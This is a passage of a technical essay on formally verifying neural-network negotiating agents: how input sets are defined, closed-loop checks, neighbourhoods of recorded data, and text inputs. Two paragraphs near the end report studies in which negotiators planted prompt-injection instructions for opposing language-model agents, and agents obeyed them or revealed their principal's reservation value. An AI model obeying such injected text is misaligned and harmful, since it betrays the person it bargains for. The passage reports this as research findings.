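For example, a seller's network outputs an ask of 0.5 both with delivery (d = 1) and without it (d = 0). A box that lets d range from 0 to 1 also contains d = 0.5, where the ask is only 0.3. The verifier reports a violation there, even though the seller cannot half deliver the good. Checking d = 0 and d = 1 as separate cases removes this false violation.

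Some systems avoid the issue by training a separate network for each option. VerticalCAS, which advises pilots on whether to climb or descend, has nine possible advisories, and its choice depends on the one it gave a second earlier. It uses nine networks, one for each previous advisory, and each takes only three physical measurements as input, so no network ever receives a value halfway between "climb" and "descend". A negotiator could use the same design for a few delivery options, but it would be impractical for a thousand combinations of extras.

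### Writing the rules down

A verifier can use a rule only if the person posing the query can state it. Most tools read VNN-LIB, a standard language for such queries. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists the problems with version 1.0. That version had no formal grammar, so different tools accepted different variants. It allowed only one network with one input and one output, and it provided no way to specify whether a number was an exact real number or a rounded one.

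Two accounts disagree about whether version 1.0 could express properties with linear arithmetic constraints, the point that matters most for the order rule. Ladner and colleagues write that it couldn't, but Roy and colleagues write that version 2.0 has the same comparisons and arithmetic operations as version 1.0. The missing grammar may explain the disagreement, since what one could write in practice depended on the tool that read it.

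Version 2.0 does have a grammar, and an order rule takes one line in it. Apart from a line that gives the version number, the seller's query would look like this:

```
(declare-network seller
  (declare-input X real [3])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))  ; clock
(assert (and (>= X[1] 0.0) (<= X[1] 1.0)))  ; previous offer
(assert (and (>= X[2] 0.0) (<= X[2] 1.0)))  ; latest offer
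(assert (<= X[1] X[2]))                     ; no lower offers
(assert (< Y[0] 0.4))                       ; ask below the floor
```

The query describes a violation, so the verifier proves the property by showing that no input satisfies all of the query's lines at once. The word "real" lets the verifier treat the network's arithmetic as exact. Roy and colleagues require whoever writes the query to allow this explicitly, because the deployed network rounds its numbers.

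The language also has "or", which can express minimum raises and delivery options, and it can multiply two inputs. A query can therefore include a budget on unit price times quantity, which the Vehicle tool can't accept, though a verifier may still be unable to solve it. Ladner and colleagues report that tools in the 2026 competition handled most of the queries in the new format and used the old version of a query when the new one contained a construct they didn't support.

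A query can now also include several networks, or several copies of one. With two copies of the seller, the owner could check that a higher offer never leads to a lower ask, because the query can describe two negotiations that differ only in the buyer's latest offer. People used to do this by merging the copies into one larger network. Roy and colleagues object that the verifier then checks a network that nobody deploys, and that it can't reuse results about one copy for the other.

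### Why a tolerance undoes a rule

Even an exactly written rule can admit impossible situations if a counterexample is allowed to break it slightly. In the made-up marketplace, 0.0001 is one cent. Suppose a policy asks 0.5 at the deadline but drops to 0.2, which is below the floor, if the buyer has lowered its offer by a cent. On a site that rejects lower offers, this policy never goes below the floor. But a tolerance of 0.0001 on b1 ≤ b2 would permit an input with a one-cent decrease, and the true property would become false.

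The 2026 competition prevents this by requiring inputs to satisfy the constraints exactly. The organisers still allow a tolerance of 0.0001 on the outputs, because two programs can run the same network on the same input and get slightly different results if they round at different points. If a claimed violation misses the output condition by no more than that, the tool receives full points, but the organisers don't treat the result as evidence against another tool's proof. For a seller, the tolerance is a hundredth of a percent of the price range, but the negotiation itself must still be one the rules permit. Ladner and colleagues call the arrangement a compromise, since even the reference program they use to settle such cases rounds its numbers.

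### When the seller's own offers are inputs

So far, the inputs have been the clock and the buyer's moves. A policy may also receive its own earlier outputs, the offers it has already made, because how much to concede next can reasonably depend on how much it has conceded already.

Take a second made-up seller that ignores the buyer's offers except to accept one that is high enough. It receives its last two asks, a1 and a2, and makes each concession half as large as the one before:

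next ask = a2 − 0.5(a1 − a2).

The seller opens with asks of $90 and $70. Its next asks are $60, $55 and $52.50, and they approach $50 without ever going below it. Since its floor is $40, the seller is safe in every negotiation.

A proof over the box still fails, because the formula gives −0.5 at a1 = 1 and a2 = 0. That input obeys the rule that a seller may not raise its ask, so adding the rule doesn't help. Assuming that both earlier asks respected the floor doesn't help either, since after asks of $100 and $40, the next one would be $10.

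The site's rules allow a seller to ask $100 and then $40, so this input belongs to M, but this seller never does that. If M is defined by the rules alone, a property can therefore be false over M even though it holds in every negotiation the seller will ever conduct.

The inputs that can arise depend on the policy. If retraining changed the share from one half to 0.7, the asks would be $90, $70, $56, $46.20 and $39.34, and the fifth would be below the floor. We can't discover this from marketplace rules alone. We need closed-loop analysis, which feeds each output back into the next input to trace the negotiation.

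### Following the loop for a fixed number of rounds

Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020) study the general problem in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*. A ReLU network chooses an action, and the environment moves to one of several possible states, just as a buyer might respond in several ways. The network receives the new state and acts again. They ask whether a property holds on every possible path.

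If the number of steps is fixed, a program can always settle the question. Checking the statement "every state in the first k steps is safe" is coNP-complete, which means that a violation is quick to confirm once found, but nobody knows a method that rules violations out quickly in every case. This is true even for a single step, so in theory following the loop is no harder than checking one decision. Properties that mix "on some path" with "on every path" are harder to check. That problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as anything a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and the best upper bound that Akintunde and his co-authors prove is exponential (coNExpTime). A reservation value needs only the simpler kind of statement, with k = 20 on the example marketplace.

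Verification time grows quickly with the number of time steps. Akintunde and colleagues tested their method on VerticalCAS, with an aircraft about 130 feet above another and descending towards it. The pilot may accelerate by any amount within a range, which they replaced with three fixed values, so the number of paths triples with each one-second step. From an initial descent of 19.5 feet per second, the aircraft stayed more than 100 feet from the other's altitude for all six seconds they examined. From 22.5 feet per second, it came within 98 feet after three seconds, despite repeated advice to climb. Showing that the slower descent was safe took 0.6 seconds for one step and nearly 800 seconds for six, which involved 729 separate programs. When they put everything into a single program, it had not finished four steps after two hours.

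A buyer on the marketplace has up to 10,001 possible offers in each round. It is better to treat each offer as a variable that can take any value in a range, because there are too many paths to list and checking only three typical offers would miss the rest. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) presents a method that allows this and also covers recurrent networks.

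Their small worked example shows how loose bounds get worse over time. A network receives two numbers between 0 and 1 at each step, and its output feeds into the next step. The interval method gives upper limits of 1, 2 and 3 for the output after one, two and three steps. The true output is always 0, because the two internal units that feed it contain the same inputs and cancel out. The interval method fails for the same reason it failed on b1 ≤ b2, but here the error grows by 1 at every step. An exact encoding as a mixed-integer program finds the right answer.

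Hosseini and colleagues therefore try the interval method first and, when it fails, use the exact encoding, with the interval bounds narrowing the search. On a simulated moon landing, they checked whether the craft's tilt was within a limit after ten steps. The combined method took about 400 to 550 seconds, compared with 1,400 to 2,200 for the exact encoding alone. An older tool ran out of time at six steps. In a test with several agents, the time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps, so checking 20 rounds of bargaining would not be routine.

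### Negotiations without a deadline

If a negotiation can go on indefinitely, no fixed number of steps covers it. Akintunde and colleagues prove that the general problem is then undecidable, meaning that no program can give the right answer for every network and environment. They build a system that imitates an arbitrary computer program, storing the contents of its memory in the digits of two real numbers. The system eventually reaches a certain state exactly when the program stops, and Turing showed that no method can decide whether a program stops for all programs. The theorem is about eventually reaching a state, but it carries over to "never goes below the floor" because, in a system with only one possible path, never reaching a state is the opposite of reaching it. Hosseini and colleagues prove a similar result for agents with memory.

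These results rule out a universal method, but they don't show that any particular negotiator is impossible to verify. The construction also depends on numbers with unlimited digits. If a marketplace deals in whole cents and the network keeps only the last few offers, there are finitely many states, and a program could in principle check them all, though there may be far too many for that to be practical.

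The usual workaround is an inductive invariant, a set of states that contains every starting state and that the system can't leave. If every state in the set is safe, the system stays safe forever, and checking this requires analyzing only one step of the loop.

For the seller that halves its concessions, the last ask minus the last concession is always $50: 70 − 20, then 60 − 10, then 55 − 5. This suggests taking X to be the pairs of asks with a2 ≤ a1 ≤ 1 and 2a2 − a1 ≥ 0.5. These pairs form a triangle that covers 1/16 of the box and contains the opening pair (0.90, 0.70). From any point in the triangle, the next ask is at least 0.5, and the new pair of asks is also in the triangle. An ordinary verifier can check both statements, since each concerns one run of the network over a polytope. Together they prove that the seller never asks less than $50, however long the negotiation lasts.

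For a trained network, someone has to find such a set. Hosseini and colleagues search for one in two ways, neither of which is certain to finish. The first search starts with the initial states and keeps adding states that can follow until there are no new ones. The second starts with all states and applies the loop repeatedly, discarding states that can no longer occur, until only safe ones remain.

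They tried both on three networks that balance a pole on a moving cart, with four different limits on how far the pole may lean. For a network with two recurrent layers, they proved in under 12 seconds per limit that the pole stays up forever. A smaller network failed at all four limits. For the third, the search timed out at two limits after nearly three hours each. The cart's physics isn't linear, so these results apply to a piecewise-linear approximation of it. Price ranges and order rules are already linear, so a negotiator would not need this approximation.

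An invariant is specific to one policy, so the owner has to recheck it after every round of training. If the seller's share changes from one half to 0.7, the triangle fails because asks of $70 and $56 lead outside it, and the seller later asks for less than its $40 floor. With a share of 0.6, the triangle also fails, but the asks approach $40 without dropping below it. So when an invariant fails, the owner still doesn't know whether the policy is unsafe or a different set would have worked.

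## What goes unchecked when the input set is built around recorded negotiations?

When nobody can write down a usable set that contains all of M, people commonly verify the network on a small region around each known example instead. A seller's owner would take the inputs from past negotiations and let every number vary a little. This excludes most of the noise that a box would include, but the proof covers little beyond what has already happened.

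### Neighbourhoods of known examples

The neighbourhood of radius ε around a recorded input contains every input whose numbers each differ from the recorded ones by at most ε, so it is a box with sides of length 2ε. For the recorded input (0.5, 0.30, 0.45) and a radius of 0.05, the clock ranges from 0.45 to 0.55, the previous offer from 0.25 to 0.35 and the latest offer from 0.40 to 0.50. X is the union of all these boxes, and the verifier checks them one at a time.

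In *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) wanted to prove their properties for all "reasonable" inputs, but they found that set hard to define in most applications. They ask, for example, what a reasonable input to a digit-reading network would be. So they "settle for" neighbourhoods of test points, assuming that inputs close to valid examples are reasonable too, and report the share of test points around which the proof succeeds. A network could score 100% on this measure and still fail on an input that is far from every test point.

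The measure is still informative. Qin and colleagues trained two networks to predict the motion of a damped pendulum. The property to verify was that the predicted energy never rises. The networks were about equally accurate on test data, but the property could be proved within a radius of 0.06 of 64% of test points for one network and 35% for the other. When each network predicted 200 steps ahead, the more provable one followed the true motion much more closely. An owner could use such results to choose between two policies, though they fall far short of a guarantee.

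Neighbourhoods are still commonly used. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) lists local robustness, which requires that small changes to an image leave its label unchanged, among the commonly used properties. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) uses neighbourhoods of training data to verify a flight controller.

Neighbourhoods can also include points outside M. According to *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025), computer vision treats every point in the input space as a valid image. The equivalent assumption fails for bargaining. On the site that rejects lower offers, a buyer may repeat an offer of 0.45, but the neighbourhood of that input includes an offer of 0.50 followed by one of 0.40, which the site would block.

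### A withdrawn offer that nobody checked

On the site that lets buyers lower their offers, suppose the owner has records of thousands of negotiations. The largest drop in them is 0.1, or $10, and one such drop came in the last round. With a radius of 0.05, the previous offer can move up by 0.05 and the latest offer down by 0.05, so the neighbourhoods allow drops of up to 0.2. The lowest ask in any of them is

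0.9 − 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.44.

The verifier proves the property for every neighbourhood, with $4 to spare.

Then a new buyer offers $51 in round 19, the seller turns it down, and the buyer offers $1 in round 20. The input is (1, 0.51, 0.01). The offer has dropped by 0.5, and the seller asks 0.9 − 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.35, or $35, which is $5 below its floor. This input lies outside every neighbourhood the verifier checked.

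A larger radius would have exposed the problem:

| Radius | Largest drop covered | Lowest ask | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.44 | Proved |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.41 | Proved |
| 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.398 | Counterexample |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.35 | Counterexample |

The records give no reason to choose a radius of 0.12 over 0.05, and a larger radius isn't always better. For example, the counterexamples in the last two rows would be spurious on the site that rejects lower offers.

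More records of the same kind wouldn't help, because no neighbourhood of radius 0.05 around a drop of 0.1 or less contains a drop of more than 0.2. This site permits every pair of offers, and pairs with a drop of more than 0.2 make up 0.8²/2 = 32% of them. If the input set had been the whole box, the verifier would have returned a counterexample at once.

### How many neighbourhoods would be enough?

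A box of radius 0.05 has sides of 0.1, so ten fit along each axis. Covering the seller's three inputs takes 10³ = 1,000 boxes, which is manageable. A policy with ten inputs would need 10¹⁰ boxes to cover the ten-dimensional unit cube. Boxes around a million records would cover at most 0.01% of that cube, even if none overlapped. At one second per proof, checking all 10¹⁰ boxes would take more than 300 years.

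Real data rarely fill the whole cube, and the rules of a negotiation can reduce the number of boxes that the records need to cover. If the ten inputs are ten successive offers, only 92,378 of the 10¹⁰ boxes contain a permitted sequence on the site that rejects lower offers, while every box does on the site that allows them. The same number of records therefore covers a far smaller share of the possible negotiations when lower offers are allowed.

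In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) measured how many test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, fall inside a neighbourhood of a training image where the network's label provably stays the same. In one example, a test image of a 1 differs from the closest training image by 0.53 in at least one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The network classifies another image, only 0.2 away from that training image, as an 8, so any provable neighbourhood of the training image must have a radius below 0.2 and can't reach the test image. Over the whole collection, such neighbourhoods covered 0% of the test images.

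That figure probably overstates the problem for a small negotiator. The distance between two images is the largest difference in any one pixel, and among hundreds of pixels at least one usually differs a lot. With three inputs and thousands of records, most ordinary negotiations would fall inside some neighbourhood, and the unusual ones would be left out. A policy that received the full history of a negotiation over several issues would have many more inputs, so its coverage would be closer to that of the digit images.

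### Input sets defined by activation patterns

Geng and colleagues propose defining X by the network's internal state instead. A ReLU unit is "on" if its input is positive and "off" otherwise. An activation pattern lists some units that must be on and some that must be off, and leaves the rest free. X is the set of all inputs, anywhere in the input space, that produce the pattern.

The pattern for the digit 1 came from running the training images of 1s through the network. A unit was marked "on" in the pattern if it was on for at least a share δ of those images, and "off" if it was on for at most 1 − δ. With δ = 0.99, a verifier proved that the network classifies every input with this pattern as a 1. Of the 1,135 test images of 1s, 959 (84%) follow the pattern. This is the only digit with a reported proof over the full input space.

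Setting δ to 1 leaves more units free, and the pattern then covers 99% of the test images of 1s. But the proof fails, and Geng and colleagues could construct inputs that followed the patterns of any two digits at once.

The made-up seller shows what this trade-off could mean in bargaining. It has one ReLU, which is off whenever b1 ≤ b2. Suppose buyers held or raised their offers in at least 99% of the recorded rounds, but not all of them. With δ = 0.99, the pattern is "off", X is the polytope b1 ≤ b2, and the proof succeeds. But because this pattern is based on usual behaviour, X excludes every withdrawn offer, even those in the records, and withdrawn offers are what can take this seller below its floor. With δ = 1, the few recorded withdrawals leave the unit free, X becomes the whole box, and the proof fails.

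Later work has enlarged the sets. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) go through the units one at a time and drop the constraint on each if the verifier can still prove the property without it. For the digit 0, this cut the pattern from 751 units to 480 and raised its coverage of test images from 72% to 99%, but it took 751 calls to the verifier. A variant that samples units at random needed only 33 calls and covered 93%.

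Those percentages are shares of test images from the same source as the training images. Geng, Wang and colleagues also measured coverage of a region of possible inputs to an ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network, the region where it advises a weak left turn in a head-on encounter. Neighbourhoods of three reference points covered 4% of this region, and the best activation pattern covered 32%. The comparison is only suggestive because the networks and tasks differ, but a set can contain nearly all examples that resemble the training data and still miss most possible inputs.

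Digit patterns concern the predicted label, but a negotiator needs a pattern that implies an acceptable ask. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a tool that accepts any output property. The tool records which inputs satisfy the property, fits a decision tree to the activations in one layer, and treats each path through the tree as a candidate rule. One rule for the digit 5 took 15 seconds to prove and covered 78% of the relevant test images. For a rule about the digit 2, the tool excluded confusion with six of the nine other digits and timed out on the rest.

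The records still limit what *Prophecy* proves. It restricts the inputs to the smallest box that contains the examples supporting the rule. If the proof fails there, it shrinks the region, if necessary to a single example, for which a proof is certain to succeed.

### Can an activation pattern be read as a bargaining situation?

The made-up seller's pattern can be translated into readable form, because "the unit is off" means exactly "the buyer has not lowered its offer". But a trained network's pattern may involve hundreds of units, each depending on many inputs. Geng, Wang and colleagues leave the translation to future work.

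In *NEUROLOGIC*, Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025) try to derive rules that relate the activation of a network's units to its inputs. For data in tables, they fit a readable formula that predicts when a unit's activation exceeds a threshold. For text, they mask a keyword and check whether the unit's activation drops below its threshold. On four small benchmarks, the rules agreed with the original networks in about 90 to 93% of cases. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that it is still a challenge to find a general method that works across tasks and models.

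A description that agrees with the pattern in 93% of cases is useful for understanding a network but not for describing the scope of a guarantee, because the remaining cases could include the negotiations that end below the floor. Currently, an owner can run the network on any negotiation to see whether it follows the pattern, but can't state in ordinary words which negotiations do. Retraining the policy also changes which situations the pattern covers.

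### Buyers choose the inputs

Unlike the people whose handwriting went into MNIST, a buyer has a stake in how the network responds, and also chooses two of the seller's three inputs. A drop from $51 to $1 may be missing from the records only because no earlier buyer knew it would work.

The records also depend on the seller that produced them. Suppose the owner's previous software accepted any offer of $45 or more. Each negotiation ended once a buyer offered that much, so no recorded input has a previous offer of $45 or more. The new policy holds out for a higher price and will regularly receive such inputs, even if buyers haven't changed.

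Announcing the guarantee could change buyers' behaviour further. A buyer who reads that the seller never goes below $40 has learned the seller's reservation value. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) measures how much surplus such a disclosure loses in simulated negotiations where an agent acts for a person. A careful rule-based agent obtained 70% of the achievable surplus on average. When Liu added one sentence revealing the agent's limit, the figure fell to zero. The simulated opponent follows a script that fully exploits a disclosed limit, so this is a worst case. If the owner also publishes how X was built, the buyer knows which offers nobody has checked.

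Negotiation experiments from the last two years show how readily tactics change, though none involved a verified negotiator. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) had 253 people write instructions for language-model negotiators, which then played about 120,000 negotiations. Entrants received feedback from a preliminary round and had five days to experiment before the final. Some used prompt injection, planting instructions for the opposing model in an ordinary message. Vaccaro and colleagues note that established negotiation theory, which grew out of studies of people, doesn't fully explain why such tactics work. Records of human negotiations are unlikely to contain these tactics.

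To isolate the effect of tactics, Liu plays each of 252 situations against seven different ones. Four of them change only what the opponent writes, not its schedule of concessions. Across 17 open-weight models, agents followed an injected instruction in 5 to 57% of the episodes that contained one, and revealed their principal's reservation value in 2 to 80% of all episodes. The made-up seller reads only numbers, so an injected sentence can't affect it. For a negotiator that reads messages, a record of the offers alone would miss the difference between tactics that change only the text.

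Behaviour can also change without anyone planning it. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared four small OpenAI models and found that one rarely adapted to the scenario while another was extremely sensitive to context. Some of the models invented alternative offers to strengthen their position. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) finds large differences between providers' models and warns that some of its results need regular recalibration as providers update their systems. If many buyers use the same provider, one update could suddenly make a seller's records out of date.

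The input belongs to M because the site's rules permit it, even though many current buyers' agents might never find the drop from $51 to $1. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) reports that language-model agents given information about what their opponents wanted modelled those preferences accurately but didn't reliably get better deals as a result. Liu also notes that today's language-model opponents often fail to exploit a reservation value they know.

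## What changes when the input is text?

Suppose the marketplace replaces its offer form with a message field, so that buyers write to the seller in their own words. The seller then receives a string, and nobody can write down the encoding that turns a bargaining situation into that string. A verifier still needs an input set, which the owner can build from the strings or from vectors that a language model computes from them.

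### Strings, and the vectors between them

A language model splits a message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a typical vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰ possible messages of 20 tokens, or about 10⁹⁴. The set is finite, so a program could in principle run the network on every message, but at a billion messages per second this would take about 3 × 10⁷⁷ years. Nearly all of these strings are gibberish and lie outside M, but a buyer can type any of them, so they all belong to D.

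For whole-cent offers, the verifier could let each price take any value in a range. A value between $30.00 and $30.01 is still a price, even if no buyer can offer it. This approach works less well for tokens. A network first looks up a vector for each token, often hundreds of numbers long. A box that contains the vectors for "accept" and "take" also contains infinitely many others, almost none of which belong to a token. Nobody can say what the network ought to do at the point halfway between "accept" and "refuse", because that point isn't a word.

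### Can a program settle the question for every string?

The claim *no message makes the seller ask less than $40* means the same as *no input satisfies the condition that the ask is below $40*. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) has as its basic question whether any input satisfies a given condition when the network is a transformer, the type behind current language models. A transformer can have an encoder, which turns a string into vectors, and a decoder, which generates an output string. Transformers with both parts are so expressive that almost all formal reasoning problems about them are undecidable, so the paper concentrates on encoders alone. Any lower bound on difficulty for encoders also holds for transformers with both parts, because they include an encoder.

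As with negotiations that have no deadline, this rules out a universal method but not a proof about a particular negotiator. If the site also limits the length of messages and replies, there are finitely many cases, and the enumeration above would settle the question given enough time. The obstacle for a real marketplace is therefore the number of cases to check.

Network size is a further obstacle. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) put the limit of the best verifier at tens of millions of trainable parameters. BERT, a small language model by current standards, has about 110 million. The researchers therefore propose verifying a small classifier that checks messages before they reach a large language model and picks out those that need special handling.

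### Enclosing a sentence and its paraphrases in a box

Casadio and colleagues built such classifiers for two kinds of message. One recognises questions like "Are you a robot?", which a chatbot may have a legal duty to answer honestly. The other recognises medical queries, on which a chatbot perhaps shouldn't give advice. Their method goes through five steps for each sentence in the training data:

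1. *Vary the sentence.* Programs add typing errors, drop, repeat or reorder words, negate verbs and change tenses. A language model also rephrases the whole sentence. One variant of "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" is "Can u tell if you are a chatbot?"
2. *Embed the variants.* A separate language model, the embedding function E, turns each string into a vector. Its training is meant to place sentences with similar meanings close together. The classifier takes 30 numbers as input.
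3. *Enclose them.* For each of the 30 numbers, a program finds the smallest and largest value among the sentence and its variants. These limits define a box, which Casadio and colleagues call a hyper-rectangle.
4. *Train the classifier.* During training, a search looks in each box for the points that the classifier handles worst, and the classifier learns from those.
5. *Verify the box.* The verifier tries to prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the same label as the original sentence.

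If x₁, …, xₚ are the vectors of the sentence and its variants, the box contains every z for which minᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ zⱼ ≤ maxᵢ xᵢⱼ in each dimension j. The smallest convex set around the same points would fit more tightly, but computing it takes on the order of p^(m/2) steps in m dimensions. For a sentence with six variants in 30 dimensions, that is 7¹⁵, or nearly 5 trillion steps. Casadio and colleagues instead rotate the coordinate axes to match the directions in which the sentences vary most, which makes the boxes smaller with little extra computation.

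The proof covers only the classifier, not the embedding function E, which has between 22 million and 2.7 billion parameters in the experiments. A person can run E on a sentence to check whether the result lies in a box, but can't run E backwards to list the sentences in the box, and so can't inspect what the specification covers. By contrast, the Vehicle tool could convert a counterexample back into metres because its user had written the encoding down.

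### Proving more or covering more

Casadio and colleagues judge a collection of boxes S₁, …, Sₗ by three measures:

- *Verifiability* is the share of boxes for which the proof succeeds.
- *Generalisability* is the share of a test set V of embedded variants that lie in at least one box, or |V ∩ (S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sₗ)| / |V|.
- *Embedding error* is the share of boxes that contain at least one sentence from a different class.

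It is hard to do well on the first two at once. These are the results for the robot questions, with a classifier that had no special training and a fast but incomplete verifier called ERAN:

| Boxes | Proved | Variants inside |
|---|---|---|
| Radius 0.005 around each sentence | 88.67% | 1.95% |
| Radius 0.05 around each sentence | 0.00% | 38.47% |
| One box for the whole class | 0.00% | 50.91% |
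| Each sentence with its word-level variants | 1.80% | 47.67% |

A larger box contains more paraphrases, but a single misclassified point anywhere in it makes the proof fail. An owner who looked only at the "Proved" column would choose the smallest boxes, which contain little besides the sentences they surround. For the medical queries, the smallest boxes had a verifiability of 97.86% and contained 10 of 11,209 variants.

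The boxes in the last row have almost the same average volume as those with a radius of 0.05, yet they contain more variants and are easier to prove. Marabou, a complete verifier, proved 11.69% of them and 1.79% of the radius-0.05 boxes, so the shape of a box matters as well as its size. Training on the worst points in the word-level boxes raised the share Marabou proved from 11.69% to 45.12%, while accuracy on test sentences fell by only about one percentage point. Adding the variants to the training data as ordinary examples did not help.

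Together, the word-level boxes fill about 6 × 10⁻²³ of the volume of the box around all the training sentences, yet they contain almost half of the variants. So for text, the share of the volume covered is a very poor guide to the share of messages covered.

In a final experiment, Casadio and colleagues combined typing errors, word changes and rephrasings by the chatbot Vicuna. Their best classifier passed the proof on 21.89% of the robot boxes, and those boxes contained 21.65% of the variants. For the medical queries, the figures were 73.47% and 70.6%. The figures in each pair are probably close because the variants counted appear to be largely the same ones used to build the boxes. Each of those variants lies inside its own box by construction, so the share of variants covered mostly repeats the share of boxes proved. A buyer's message was not used to build the boxes, so it is probably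 less likely to fall inside one.

Embedding errors were rare. At most 3 of the 3,400 robot boxes contained a variant of a sentence from the other class, and none of the medical boxes did. One such variant was "You a chump", from "Are you a chump?". The other class in the robot collection includes some sentences worded much like the real questions, such as the scrambled "are robot you you a", so the low rate isn't just due to comparing unrelated sentences. But neither collection separates acceptances from refusals, and the rate could be higher for messages that share most of their words but have opposite meanings.

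The same method produced safeNLP, a set of problems that Casadio and colleagues contributed to the verification competition in 2024. The competition still used it in 2026, when the winning tool entered every benchmark, according to Ladner and colleagues. A tool earns as many points for a counterexample as for a proof, and the counterexample need not be the vector of any sentence. A high score on safeNLP therefore shows that a tool can prove or disprove properties of such boxes, but not that the classifiers are reliable or that the boxes contain the messages people send.

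### "I accept 40" and "I can't accept 40"

In bargaining, one small word can reverse the terms. Suppose the seller uses a classifier to decide whether a message accepts its ask of $40, and suppose the embedding function produces vectors of only two numbers. The values here are made up:

| Message | Vector |
|---|---|
| I accept 40 | (0.20, 0.70) |
| I can accept 40 | (0.40, 0.80) |
| ok, 40, I accept | (0.30, 0.60) |
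| I can't accept 40 | (0.35, 0.75) |

The box around the three acceptances runs from 0.20 to 0.40 in one direction and from 0.60 to 0.80 in the other, so it also contains the refusal. If the verifier proves that the classifier labels every point in this box as an acceptance, the proof is correct, but it guarantees that the seller will misread "I can't accept 40". More training can't fix this, because a classifier that recognised the refusal would fail verification.

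Figures from Casadio and colleagues suggest that real embedding functions could cause the same trouble. To discard variants that have drifted in meaning, they keep only those whose vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.6 with the original. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it equals 1 when they point the same way. With their smallest embedding function, the filter removed only 131 of 17,340 word-level variants of the robot questions. Negation was one of six kinds of word change, so if all six were equally common, at least 2,759 of the 2,890 negated sentences passed.

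This is harmless for a robot question, since "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?" still asks about the chatbot's identity. Casadio and colleagues did not use negation on the medical queries, because turning "pain when straightening knee" into "no pain when straightening knee" makes the right label unclear. Anyone who adapted the method to bargaining would have to leave out more than negation, because deleting a random word can delete "not" and a typing error can turn 45.50 into 46.50.

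Rephrasing a sentence with a language model risks changing its class. Two people checked 50 of Vicuna's rephrasings of robot questions. One judged that the original label no longer fitted 20% of them, and the other judged 24%. They often disagreed about which sentences had changed class, so even people may find it hard to decide which messages belong to a class.

Casadio and colleagues remove an unwanted sentence from a box by moving one side inwards until the sentence is outside. They choose the side that excludes the fewest wanted sentences. In the made-up example, both available cuts remove "I can accept 40" along with "I can't accept 40". The procedure also works only on refusals that someone has included in the data.

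### Properties that hold whatever the message means

These difficulties arise because the correct label depends on what the message means. The reservation value requirement can be simpler. If a network turns the buyer's message directly into an ask, that ask must be at least 0.4 whatever the message means. Mixing acceptances, refusals and nonsense in the input set then makes the proof harder, but the proof is still valid.

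Such a set is easy to write down. Many embedding functions scale every vector to length 1, so each number in the vector lies between −1 and 1. If the vectors have 30 numbers, the box from −1 to 1 in every dimension contains the vector of every possible string. A proof over this box would cover all 10⁹⁴ messages of 20 tokens, and longer ones too, without requiring any paraphrases. However, the verifier may find violations at vectors that no string produces. Because nobody can run E backwards, the owner might be unable to tell whether any message triggers a given violation.

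A limit on the ask also isn't enough if a network has to extract the buyer's price from a message. The made-up seller accepts when the buyer's latest offer is at least as high as its ask, and so far the marketplace has supplied that offer as a number. If a buyer writes, "I can't do 50, but I'd pay 30," and the network extracts $50 as the offer, the seller accepts and may end up selling for $30. A site can prevent this by taking the price from a separate field and treating only that number as binding. The message can then still influence the ask, but it can't change the price the seller agreed to.

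### Input sets made of strings

An owner can avoid the vectors between sentences by specifying the strings directly, for example by starting with a message and listing the permitted replacements for each word. A ten-word message with five options per word has 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, versions. The verifier can enclose the options for each word in a box and compute one bound for all the versions. This bound may be loose, but if it is high enough, the property holds for every version.

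Casadio and colleagues review several methods of this kind. One of them, Abstract Recursive Certification (ARC), lets the user define changes to a string as small programs, and saves time by reusing calculations for strings that start the same way. The proof covers every string that the listed changes can produce from the given message, and no others. The user needs to choose these changes carefully, because in one collection of sentence pairs, for example, replacing "good" with "best" can change whether one sentence follows from the other.

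A grammar, by contrast, doesn't need a recorded message to start from. It is a set of rules that generate strings, such as these for offers on the made-up marketplace:

```
message  → greeting offer delivery
greeting → (nothing) | "Hi," | "Hello,"
offer    → "I offer" price | "I can pay" price | "My price is" price
price    → $0.00 | $0.01 | ... | $100.00
delivery → (nothing) | "with delivery" | "without delivery"
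```

These rules generate 3 × 3 × 10,001 × 3 = 270,027 messages. At 1,000 messages per second, a program could run the network on all of them in four and a half minutes, with no relaxation and no spurious violations. But enumerating whole negotiations is infeasible, because 20 such messages can form more than 10¹⁰⁸ sequences.

The greater advantage of a grammar is that it fixes what each string means. An ordinary program can read the price and the delivery choice from any of these messages without error and pass them to the network as numbers. This restores the encoding, so the proofs for the numerical seller apply to every message the grammar generates, but "I could maybe stretch to forty-five if you throw in delivery" isn't one of them. The researchers who compiled the robot questions also used a grammar, but added sentences from crowd workers and existing collections.

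### Translating a requirement from plain language

Foundation models, large models trained on broad data, can also help write the query. *Talking with Verifiers* (Elboher, Peleg and colleagues, 2026) starts from a requirement in ordinary English, for example that a classifier should recognise a bird even if its beak is hidden. A language model extracts the object (the beak) and the change (hiding it). An image model then finds the beak in a particular photograph, and the user can approve or reject the result. Finally, a program writes a query that lets the beak's pixels vary, and an ordinary verifier answers it.

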